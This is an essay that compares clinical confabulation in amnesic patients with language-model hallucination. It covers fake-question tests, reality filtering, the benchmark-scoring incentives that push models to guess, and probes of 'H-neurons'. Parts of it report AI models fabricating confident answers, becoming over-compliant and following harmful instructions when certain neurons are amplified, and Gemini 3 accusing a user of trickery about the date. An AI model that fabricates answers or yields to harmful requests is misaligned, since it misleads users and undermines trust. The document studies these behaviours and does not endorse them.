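In 1977, Mercer and colleagues asked patients questions so hard that most healthy people answered "I don't know". In a second session, the examiner repeated the questions that a patient had not answered, claiming that the patient had answered them before and that the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Patients who confabulated more did not answer more of these questions. But the researchers had to assume that the patients didn't know the answers.

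Schnider and colleagues avoided that assumption by asking about things that do not exist. Half of their 30 questions were about real people, places and words ("Who is Prince Charles?", "Where is Los Angeles?", "What is a gazelle?"), and half were about invented ones ("Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?", "What is a water-cove?"). The examiner told patients only to answer as well as they could. Fifteen amnesic patients and 12 healthy people of similar age and education took the test. The patients included five of the six who acted on their confabulations. The confabulating patients were no more likely than the others to answer the fake questions.

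Nahum and colleagues later gave 25 patients a version of the same questionnaire, with 15 fake questions. Twenty patients invented no answers to these, and the other five invented between one and five each. In total, the group answered 15 of 375 fake questions, or only 4 per cent. The seven patients who acted on their confabulations answered 7 of 105. One of them, a 61-year-old woman, gave 15 false answers on Dalla Barba's battery but answered only one fake question.

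In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte argue that patients' answers to the "I don't know" questions on Dalla Barba's battery have disproved the gap-filling account. If patients invented answers wherever memory failed, they would invent them for questions such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?", but they generally do not.

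"Disproved" is a little strong, because all of Schnider's fake questions concern general knowledge, about which patients seldom confabulate. A better test would use unanswerable questions about the patient's own past, and the results on those are mixed. Kopelman reports that two confabulating patients, C and a woman known as AB, scored 5 and 7.5 false answers on such questions, while healthy people averaged 2. On unanswerable questions about general knowledge, the two scored 1 and 1.3, below the healthy average of 2. Dalla Barba himself, with Decaix, described an exception in 2009, a man with Korsakoff syndrome who consistently answered questions like the one about 13 March 1985.

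Yet answering such questions doesn't identify confabulators either, since Kopelman's patient E, who did not confabulate, also scored 5 on the personal questions. And C did not invent all of his answers. One was his old job as an aircraft technician.

Most confabulating patients, then, have no general urge to fill gaps. Some may be too ready to answer questions about their own lives, but a wish to hide ignorance would not explain why they readily admit that they have never heard of Princess Lolita.

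### What gap-filling may still explain

Schnider thinks that gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations, the false accounts that patients give in conversation, but not the confabulations that patients act on. One of his 1996 patients, a 53-year-old woman who played down any mention of her bad memory, is a plausible example of gap-filling. When asked where she was, she made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in another city. When asked about her plans for the day, she described unrealistic activities but never tried to carry them out. Her doctors could not tell whether she believed what she said.

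Nahum and colleagues also found a statistical association between the two tests. Patients who gave more false answers on Dalla Barba's battery tended to answer more fake questions. But only 15 patients have scores on both tests. The three with the most false answers on the battery (21, 15 and 12) invented answers to five, one and two fake questions respectively. Of the other 12, only one answered any fake questions, and he had given just two false answers on the battery. Because the association depends on three patients, it is a reason to run a larger study and not much more.

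Intrusions in word lists seem to have a different cause. In the 1996 study, patients who added more false words also tended to recall more of the correct ones and to do better when asked to produce words quickly. Schnider and colleagues concluded that intrusions are a side effect of searching harder through a poor memory. The woman with 37 intrusions was mostly recalling words from other tests, some taken days before, so she was remembering things from the wrong occasion. A patient who had given up searching would have made fewer mistakes.

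### Do patients say what they wish were true?

A related account holds that patients confabulate to make their situation more bearable. Conway and Tacchi proposed it in 1996, and Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues developed it after finding that confabulations tended to be pleasant. On this account, a patient who is told that he is disabled and in hospital might claim to be at work because he would prefer to be there.

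Many confabulations are unpleasant, however. One of Nahum's patients believed that his wife and daughter had just died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both regularly visited him. A man in the 1996 study was deeply worried that he might not get leave from military duties the next day. The baseline is also a problem. An ordinary day at work is better than a hospital ward, so a patient who merely recalls old habits will seem to be embellishing his situation, even if wishes have nothing to do with it.

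Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material weakens the brain's check on whether a memory refers to the present. Nineteen healthy people saw sets of pictures in two rounds, and in the second had to say whether each picture had already appeared in that round. Patients who act on their confabulations do badly at this task. When pictures first appeared in the second round, the volunteers correctly rejected 96.2 per cent of the pleasant ones and 96.7 per cent of the neutral ones. The brain signal that Schnider's laboratory associates with the check was equally strong for both kinds.

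This counts only slightly against Fotopoulou's account. A pleasant landscape photograph does not represent a wish about one's own life, and the volunteers had no disability to make more bearable. Wishes could also influence the content of a confabulation without causing it, as Schnider and Dalla Barba both allow.

### Why a model guesses

Unlike most of these patients, language models often answer questions about things that don't exist, partly because they lack knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang try to prove how much missing knowledge contributes, then explain why later training fails to stop models from guessing.

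They start from a simpler task than answering questions, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. A language model can do this too, if researchers treat every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability as one it accepts. An answer that the model cannot tell from a valid one is an answer it may produce. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − corrections

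The error rate when judging is measured on an equal mix of valid and invalid answers. The corrections are small if there are many more plausible wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a mismatch raises the loss.

Judging is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar noun, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from her name, so it can know the date only if the training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20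 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

A pretrained model could avoid these errors by giving "I don't know" a very high probability after every question, but it would then be bad at predicting human text, where a date nearly always follows "She was born on". Kalai and colleagues asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

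Training the model as an assistant could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen often enough because of the way developers score models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

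E = p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, a guess that is 20 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2, compared with zero for abstaining. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 20 points and produce about 80 fabrications. If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score of the same guess is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

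| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 20% likely to be right | Expected score, 80% likely to be right | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 | 75% |

The last column is k/(1 + k), the point at which the expected score is zero. Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

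The two halves of this argument are not equally well supported. The result about pretraining is a theorem, but it covers arbitrary facts and does little to explain popular misconceptions, which appear many times in the training text. The arithmetic of scoring is indisputable, but the claim that benchmarks keep assistants guessing is an inference about how developers respond to leaderboards, and the paper does not test it by retraining a model under different scoring rules. Still, this claim fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that inviting two models to say "I don't know" removed most of the errors the study had labelled confabulations.

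For models, then, the popular argument's premise is about half right. Missing knowledge makes a wrong answer likely if the model answers, but training influences whether it answers. Patients have had no comparable training, and C was not rewarded for naming a year.

### Neurons that predict a false answer

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked inside models for the tendency to answer regardless of whether they know the answer. A neuron here is one of the many numbers that a layer computes while transforming each token's list, and it has little in common with a brain cell beyond the name. The researchers asked each model trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. (Farquhar and colleagues would not call these consistent errors confabulations.) They measured how much each neuron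 contributed as the model produced the key words of its answer, then fitted a probe to tell false answers from correct ones using as few neurons as possible. In every model, fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough. The researchers call the neurons whose activity pointed towards a false answer "H-neurons".

The table shows the percentage of new answers that the probe correctly classified as true or false. The figures in brackets are for probes that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last column covers questions about invented things, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?", which are much like the question about Princess Lolita.

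| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

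These are good results for so few neurons, except that the probe for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance on questions about things that don't exist. In Mistral 7B, random neurons did so well on the same questions that the 91 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors between 0 and 3. As activity increased, models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers) and misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when the user doubted them, and followed harmful instructions. The increases were uneven, and in the smallest model the tendency to give way to a doubting user eventually fell again. Gao and colleagues call what these behaviors have in common over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety, and they consider fabricating an answer one form of it. They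 concede that simply turning the neurons down is too crude a remedy.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and found a smaller role for the neurons. The probes could still detect hallucinations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for Gemma scored 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

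Switching off the H-neurons had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6 to 47.7. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2, so only about one percentage point of its drop was specific to the H-neurons. Accuracy may have fallen, even though these neurons are linked to false answers, because the scoring program counted refusals as wrong. A model that stopped guessing would lose the points it had gained from lucky guesses, as Kalai's arithmetic predicts. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether this happened or the model was simply damaged, and Cavus and colleagues did not measure over-compliance or general ability.

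They also found that, of the 22 neurons the probe selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and refitting the probe on resampled data often produced a different selection. The probe evidently detects a pattern spread over many neurons and selects a few of them more or less arbitrarily. H-neurons therefore shouldn't be seen as the place in the model where fabrication happens, comparable to the posterior orbitofrontal cortex in clinical confabulation.

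Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar probes on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes averaged 0.783 on the same scale when tested on the subject they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the other subjects, barely better than guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that fabrication has no universal signature inside a model.

Their tasks were not all factual questions, though. They included classifying the sentiment of financial news, judging whether an action was wrong, and spotting vulnerable computer code. A model that labels a positive headline "neutral" has made a mistake but has hardly invented anything. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between sets of factual questions, where a probe trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions. The two results are compatible if the probes detect something that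 many false factual answers share and other kinds of mistakes lack.

### Is compliance a kind of embarrassment?

Gao and colleagues compare an over-compliant model to people who lie to win approval. This seems similar to Bonhoeffer's embarrassed patient, who would rather invent something than disappoint the doctor. But confabulating patients, by definition, do not intend to deceive anyone, as people who lie for approval do.

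Embarrassment and compliance also lead to different behaviour when someone challenges an answer. Someone who invents an answer to save face has a reason to defend it. Henry defended his mistake about his marriage with the story of the adoption. A model with amplified H-neurons instead tends to abandon an answer when the user doubts it, even if the answer was right. Embarrassment also would not explain why such a model would help with a weapon.

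The timing also doesn't fit the idea that models invent answers to please users. Gao and colleagues found that their probes also worked on the same models before assistant training, when the models had only learned to predict text and no user had graded their answers. The neurons changed relatively little during later training. A simpler explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text the way it began. In human writing, an answer usually follows a question, and an elaboration usually follows a premise, whether or not the premise is true. A model that has learned this will look eager to please without caring what people think of it.

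A version of Mercer's trick could help to separate missing knowledge from compliance. Researchers could collect questions to which a model replies "I don't know", then ask them again in a new conversation, adding that the model answered last time but nobody saved the answer. This remark adds no information about the subject. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, the model should still abstain, whereas an over-compliant model should start to fabricate, and do so more when its H-neurons are amplified. Machine-learning researchers already study how models respond to pressure from users, so they might have thought of this test without neuropsychology, but the patients' results from 1977 would give them a comparison.

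### Asking healthy people and models the same questions

Patients are few and tire easily, so researchers may want to use healthy volunteers instead. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a task for both people and language models. It builds on a well-known experiment in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later falsely remember "sleep". Their version would use ambiguous or misleading cues to draw on long-term memory instead of a list that participants have just learned. They plan to record people's accuracy and reaction times, and they expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vague. They have not yet reported results.

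To test methods of detecting false answers, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer questions from memory, then paired each invented answer with a correct one of similar length. The 212 pairs cover nine subjects, from finance to Python programming. For example, the participant might say that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 corrects misfolded proteins, when it actually cuts DNA. Marín calls this "provoked confabulation". Marín wanted to avoid a flaw in other test sets, whose false answers come from language models told to write something false and may carry traces of that instruction. But all 212 invented answers came from one person, so they may reflect that person's habits.

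The participant was also guessing, and presumably knew it. By contrast, the man in the 1996 study who added 26 false words to his lists seemed convinced that the examiner had read them out. He also went into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. A healthy person who makes up an account of CRISPR can say at any moment that it was a guess, and will not try to act on it. Whatever failed in the man presumably still works in healthy volunteers, so an experiment on them cannot show what happens when it fails.

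Healthy volunteers may be adequate substitutes for patients in studies of false answers on memory tests, since they make similar mistakes after a long delay. But findings about these errors may not apply to the confabulations that patients act on. Volunteers who have to guess may be more useful than patients for comparison with language models, because they lack the answer, know what an answer usually looks like and have been told to reply, much like the situation Kalai and colleagues describe.

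## Mistaking old information for current fact

C's claim about his job as an aircraft technician had once been true, so guessing does not explain it. Many of the confabulations that patients act on also draw on things that were once true. Schnider describes a retired psychiatrist who kept walking out of her therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files because she believed a court was expecting her. Schnider thinks such patients recall real parts of their past but cannot sense that these no longer apply.

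This account seems unusually easy to apply to language models, because they also give answers that used to be true, and one leading model rejected the current date.

### A filter for what is current

What a person sees, hears or thinks can bring up memories, most of which have nothing to do with the present. Schnider proposes that the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex signals when a memory does not belong to the present, which keeps the person from mistaking it for current reality. He calls this reality filtering. If brain damage stops this signal, every memory that comes up feels current, which would explain why the psychiatrist goes looking for her patients.

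Brain recordings from healthy volunteers suggest that the filter is very fast. Its signal appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture brings up a memory, whereas activity linked to recognising the picture appears at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the filter acts before a person knows what the memory is, a patient whose filter has failed has no feeling of doubt to reason about, which may be why arguing with these patients achieves so little. Schnider reports that one man in Berne agreed that the view from his window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

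### The same pictures twice

In 1996, Schnider and colleagues devised a task to measure this confusion. In each of 120 trials, the patient sees a line drawing for two seconds and says whether it has already appeared. Eight drawings appear six times and 72 appear once. This gives 40 chances to recognise a repeat (a hit) and 80 chances to mistake a first appearance for a repeat (a false positive).

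An hour later, the patient sees the same drawings in a second run, but a different eight are repeated. The examiner asks the patient to forget the first run and count only repeats within the second. Every drawing now looks familiar, so the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from this run or the earlier one. The score for temporal context confusion (TCC) is:

TCC = FP₂/hits₂ − FP₁/hits₁

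FP is the number of false positives, and the subscripts mark the run. Suppose a patient makes 30 hits in each run, with 6 false positives in the first and 21 in the second. The score is 21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5. Subtracting the first run's ratio corrects for generally poor memory, and dividing by hits roughly corrects for a tendency to say yes.

In 1996, five of the six patients who acted on their confabulations took the task. All five scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy volunteer, and the other amnesic patients did about as well as the volunteers. In 2012, Nahum and colleagues reported average scores of 0.52 for patients who acted on confabulations and 0.18 for other amnesic patients. These averages fell on either side of 0.3, the score that had separated the groups before, but some individual scores overlapped.

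A high score could mean that new memories are too weak to compete with old ones. Schnider and Radek Ptak tested this in 1999 with four runs of the task. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* summarises the study, which compared six patients who acted on confabulations with 12 who had similar amnesia but did not. If weak new memories were the cause, the confabulating patients should have missed more repeats. They recognised about as many repeats as the other patients, but only their false positives climbed steeply from run to run, so the cause was evidently old memories that stayed active.

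Patients with higher scores on the task were also more disoriented, and in a five-year follow-up of eight patients, only those whose scores returned to normal stopped confabulating. Most of this evidence comes from Schnider's laboratory, although *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (2010) replicated the basic result in three patients. Schnider concedes that the task may predict confusion poorly among patients who share one cause of brain damage, as in a study by Asaf Gilboa and colleagues. He also says that reality filtering has failed in only a fairly small proportion of patients who give false accounts in conversation.

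### Learning that something no longer comes

Patients who act on confabulations have plenty of chances to find out that they are wrong. The psychiatrist kept expecting her patients even though she never found them. Animals normally stop responding to a cue once it no longer brings a reward, which psychologists call extinction, but monkeys with damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex keep responding. This region has many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and Schnider thinks the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as out of date.

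To test this idea, Nahum and colleagues showed patients two faces and asked them to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk kept returning to the same face. After four to six correct choices, it did not appear, which meant it had switched to the other face. Patients who acted on confabulations chose the old face 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for other amnesic patients.

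This strongly supports the idea that these patients have trouble abandoning old expectations, but that may not be their only problem, since the two groups also differed in delayed recall of words and, less sharply, in how often they abandoned a face that had just been right. When healthy people do the second run of the picture task, the orbitofrontal region most often damaged in these patients becomes active. But Schnider notes that only a minority of people with typical orbitofrontal damage develop lasting confusion, and nearly all of those eventually recover. Other parts of the brain can apparently perform the same function or learn to perform it.

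### Dalla Barba's rival account

Dalla Barba thinks confabulation reflects a fault in the whole sense of personal time. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, he and La Corte distinguish two kinds of awareness. Temporal consciousness lets people experience something as part of their own past, present or future. Knowing consciousness covers impersonal facts, such as who used to be president. People whose hippocampi have been destroyed on both sides lose temporal consciousness, so they have amnesia but do not confabulate. Confabulating patients still have temporal consciousness, but it works badly, and they mistake habits and repeated events for single episodes.

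A doctor asked CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, how her illness had begun. She answered that her throat had been so sore that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about their own past, current whereabouts and future, but not about impersonal knowledge.

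The two accounts are similar, and Schnider considers them compatible, but he objects that Dalla Barba has not proposed an experiment to test his theory. Dalla Barba's account more directly explains CA's mistake about how a past event happened. Schnider can explain such mistakes only by adding that patients store their unfiltered thoughts as if they were real events and recall them later. Dalla Barba also offers an explanation for why habits turn up so often, although the reason may simply be that people remember things better when they have done them many times.

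Like C, TA had good general knowledge. This complicates the comparison with language models, which go out of date on impersonal facts such as office-holders, prices and software versions.

### Models that are behind the times

A model's parametric knowledge largely stops at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data, so it may name a minister who has since resigned. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where a model's knowledge ends, shows that even the cutoff can be unclear. Several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers used newer text in later stages of training. Some models state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from well after their training ended. A search tool does not always help, because a model may not detect that a question depends on the date.

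The best-known case of a model rejecting the date is from November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day early. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the year, its replies accused him of trickery. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, its output included the phrase "a massive case of temporal shock" as a description of its own condition.

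Users have reported similar errors in other versions of Gemini. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, it apologised for its "complete error" but repeated the mistake in the same reply, saying that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

The man in Berne also defended a false belief against the evidence, but he kept it while looking out of the window, whereas Gemini 3 changed its answer after one web search. Gemini 3 also had very little evidence at first, because its training text stopped in 2024 and only the user had told it that the date was later. It could still have safely guessed that the date was some time after its cutoff, since people can only use a released model after its training data end. The cutoff year itself is a poor guess for the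 current year. Developers could train models to make that inference or put the date in the instructions, as many already do.

### Where a model keeps the date

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models have two separate notions of the current year. They learn an associative notion during pretraining, from how language is tied to its time, and a declarative notion, which they need to state the year, only in later training. After that training, both notions usually fall within a year of the cutoff. However, they depend on different causal mechanisms, and existing methods for updating the declarative notion do not reliably change the associative one. A model might therefore state the right year and still answer as if it were an earlier one. Gemini 2.5's apology looks like an example of this, although one forum post cannot establish the cause.

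Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied how models recall facts that were true at a particular time. They identified what they call temporal heads, which are attention heads (components that work in parallel within each layer) that respond to numeric dates, such as "In 2004", and to descriptions of a time in words. When the researchers disabled these heads, models became worse at recalling facts tied to a date, but not at recalling facts that don't change or at answering questions in general. Adjusting the heads' values could also make a model give a fact from a different time.

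This is good causal evidence, but the heads have a different function from Schnider's filter. They help a model use a date in the prompt. The filter is supposed to reject memories that come up unprompted and are no longer relevant. No one has yet shown that a model has a component that does this, or that the model gives out-of-date answers when such a component fails.

Models may not need such a component in the way people do. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so it stores no new memories that could compete with older ones. Text is also its only source of information about the present. The psychiatrist was surrounded by evidence that she was a patient, including the therapy sessions themselves. A model without a date in its context window has no such evidence to ignore, so its mistake is closer to that of a traveller who has been out of contact for a year than to hers.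 The clinical account is relevant only if the correct information is available, in the weights or the context window, and the model uses the old information anyway.

### Is the parallel "formal"?

In *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, Borrill (2026) makes the much bolder claim that the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and language model hallucination is "formal" rather than metaphorical. Both systems, he argues, commit to each step without ever checking it against reality. He finds the same fault in email and in cloud storage such as iCloud. He supports the claim about confabulation with five comparisons.

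| Property | Korsakoff confabulation, per Borrill | Language model, per Borrill | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How content arises | Filling gaps from familiar patterns | Predicting one token at a time | Most confabulating patients have no general urge to fill gaps |
| Direction in time | Forward only, with no review of past episodes | Forward only, since each token depends on earlier ones | True of models, but healthy people also speak one word at a time |
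| Conviction | The patient believes the memory | The output is fluent and confident | Belief and fluency are different properties |
| How errors come to light | A caregiver must correct them | Someone must check the facts | Largely true, but semantic entropy flags many errors without outside facts |
| Root cause | Hippocampal damage, so no "commit" to memory | The architecture, so no "reflection" | The brain damage is wrong, and the two faults are different |

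The last row is the worst. Korsakoff syndrome classically damages the mammillary bodies and the dorsomedial thalamus, a relay to the frontal lobes. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions. Schnider disputes their view of the hippocampus but also says that confabulating patients often have no damage there, so both sides contradict Borrill.

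"No commit" doesn't fit the picture task either, because a patient can mistake a drawing from the first run for one in the second only if the first run left a memory.

The whole argument has a more basic problem. Borrill says that healthy human memory is also forward-only, so this property cannot explain why only the patients confabulate like this. A model likewise generates its true and false sentences in the same way, so that process cannot explain why some of them are false.

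The parallel is also not formal in the mathematical sense. Borrill calls it an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one matching between the parts of two structures that preserves the relations between them. To show this, he would have to list the parts of each system and their relations, then show that the matching preserves those relations. Instead he gives four general conditions that both systems are supposed to meet. Two systems can meet the same general conditions without being isomorphic. For example, chess and draughts are both games for two players on a board of 64 squares.

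### A picture task for models

Schnider's task suggests a more useful comparison, because it can show whether a model confuses old information with current information when it has both. The simplest version would put two lists in the context window, with the same items in a different order, and ask after each item in the second list whether it had already appeared in that list. The score could be the same, but researchers would have to control for several things that matter less with patients:

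- **Exact matching.** The context window holds the first list word for word, so a model might solve the task by looking up the item and its position. Describing each item differently each time would make this harder.
- **Distance.** Repeats within the second list would usually be closer together than an item's appearances in the two lists. A model could use distance alone unless researchers varied the gaps so that it was no guide.
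- **Frequency.** In the 1996 task, some drawings appeared six times in the first run and others once. Researchers should balance this, or vary it on purpose to see whether often-repeated items cause more errors, as habits seem to in patients.
- **Earlier answers.** One wrong "yes" in the context window could lead to more. Asking each question in a fresh copy of the conversation would prevent this.
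- **Bias towards one answer.** A model that said yes to everything in both runs would have a TCC score of 80/40 − 80/40 = 0, which looks perfect. One that always said no would have no hits to divide by. (One of Schnider's patients was so suspicious of the second run that he did reject every item.) Researchers should report hits and false positives separately.

A second version would test parametric knowledge, the source of most out-of-date answers. Researchers could choose facts that changed before the training cutoff, such as who ran a company in 2021 and in 2023. They would keep only the questions that the model answered correctly for both dates, to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of an error. They would then put today's date in the prompt and ask who runs the company now, using only companies whose leader has not changed since 2023. They would also need to balance how often each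 name appears in the training text, since someone who ran a company for twenty years will probably be mentioned far more often than a successor.

Based on the patients' results, disabling a filter like Schnider's should increase false positives in the second list while leaving hits about the same. It should also make the model name more former chief executives without making it worse at the dated questions. The temporal heads are an obvious place to start, but Park's results suggest that disabling them would damage the dated answers too. If every intervention that produces out-of-date answers also damages recall, the models tested probably have no separate filter.

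## Strategic retrieval: searching memory and checking what comes back

Some false reports, such as a patient's errors in retelling a Bible story, cannot be explained by a failure to notice that a memory is out of date. Several psychologists therefore blame faulty strategic retrieval, the deliberate part of remembering, in which a person decides what to look for, searches for it and checks what comes back. Their theory is relevant to language models because a model can also store a fact and fail to produce it.

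### From a question to a memory

Some questions need no strategy. Most people who hear "What is your sister's name?" have the answer at once, because the question brings up the memory automatically. "Who came to your fortieth birthday party?" usually takes more work:

1. **Framing a cue.** The person works out roughly what she is looking for: which year it was, where she lived, who her friends were.
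2. **Searching.** She uses this cue to bring up memories. If no guests come to mind, she tries another cue, such as the photographs.
3. **Feeling of rightness.** She remembers her aunt carving a ham, and has a quick sense that the memory does or doesn't belong to that party. She has this sense before she can give reasons for it.
4. **Checking.** She compares the memory with other things she knows. If her aunt had died by then, the ham must belong to another party.

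Burgess and Shallice (1996) based their version of this account on how healthy volunteers recalled recent everyday events. They proposed three control processes. The first specifies what kind of memory would answer the question, the second keeps checking whether the retrieved memory fits the question and the rest of the recollection, and the third is deliberate reasoning about whether it is plausible. Damage to different processes should produce different kinds of confabulation. Burgess and Shallice also compared patients' errors with the slips that healthy people make, and saw confabulation as partly an exaggeration of those normal slips.

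In *Strategic retrieval and the frontal lobes* (1997), Morris Moscovitch and Brenda Melo contrasted strategic retrieval with automatic retrieval. Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues later gave more weight to the feeling of rightness, which they attribute to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a midline region that overlaps with the one Schnider studies. On their account, patients confabulate only when they retrieve a faulty memory and then fail to reject it. Healthy people also retrieve faulty memories, but they usually reject the worst of them.

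There is good evidence that searching memory is separate from storing it. McCormick and colleagues describe a study that sampled sixteen events from people's lives over an extended period and later tested their memory of those events. Patients with damage around the hippocampus recalled fewer events than healthy people, and in much less detail. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled only slightly fewer events than healthy people and described those they recalled just as fully, but they did not spontaneously use strategies to put the events in order. However, a poor search should mainly cause omissions, so the theory must also include a fault in cueing or checking to explain why patients make false claims.

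### Gilboa's test

Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues tested the strategic retrieval theory against Schnider's in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006). They studied patients who had had a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, some of whom had acted on false beliefs. The patients took a version of Schnider's picture task, which measures confusion between an earlier run and the current one. A second version used pictures that closely resembled earlier ones, to test memory for what a picture showed rather than when it appeared. Finally, the patients told well-known fairy tales and Bible stories.

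Some patients who did not confabulate also showed temporal confusion, so it is neither sufficient for confabulation nor specific to it. The confabulating patients also had trouble with the look-alike pictures and put more false details into the stories. The errors in the stories are the most informative result. Confusion about when something happened is unlikely to explain them, because a story like Little Red Riding Hood has no date in the teller's own life.

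Nahum and colleagues, from Schnider's laboratory, reply that Gilboa's patients were not matched for severity of amnesia, which may make the picture task less reliable. They also report that in their own data, errors on the face task (choosing the old face after the disk had moved) and delayed word recall together correctly classified all ten patients who acted on confabulations and 89 per cent of the others. This accuracy is impressive but inflated, because the researchers chose the two measures from a long list and tested them on the same patients.

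The other reply comes from brain recordings. Schnider reports that when healthy people recognise that a picture only resembles an earlier one, the brain produces a signal as early as the one for reality filtering, but with the opposite electrical polarity. He concludes that these are separate processes and allows that both may contribute to confabulation in some patients. This concession matters because, if the brain compares a memory's content with the past that early, before conscious recognition, it has something like the fast check that Moscovitch and Gilboa need.

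### Do patients confabulate about general facts?

Most language model fabrications that cause trouble concern facts about the world, so a clinical theory is more useful here if it also covers semantic memory. Patients tested with Dalla Barba's battery mostly confabulate about themselves. The 19 patients who took it in Nahum's study gave an average of 6.1 false answers about their experiences and present situation, but only 0.8 about facts. Eighteen gave at least one false answer about themselves, and five gave at least one about facts. Nahum and colleagues also cite a patient with extremely severe confusion about reality who did not confabulate about facts.

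Patients make more errors on other tasks. Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked for related events from their own lives and history, and the confabulating patients supplied more false details about both. Perhaps this is because the patients had to search harder. "What is the capital of France?" has a ready answer, but a patient telling a whole story must keep finding the next part and rejecting what doesn't belong.

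Nahum and colleagues think that confabulations about facts probably have a different mechanism from those about patients' own lives. Both kinds were associated with slowness in switching between two sequences, but only confabulations about patients' own lives were significantly correlated with temporal confusion (0.69, compared with 0.45 for facts). In a group of 19, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

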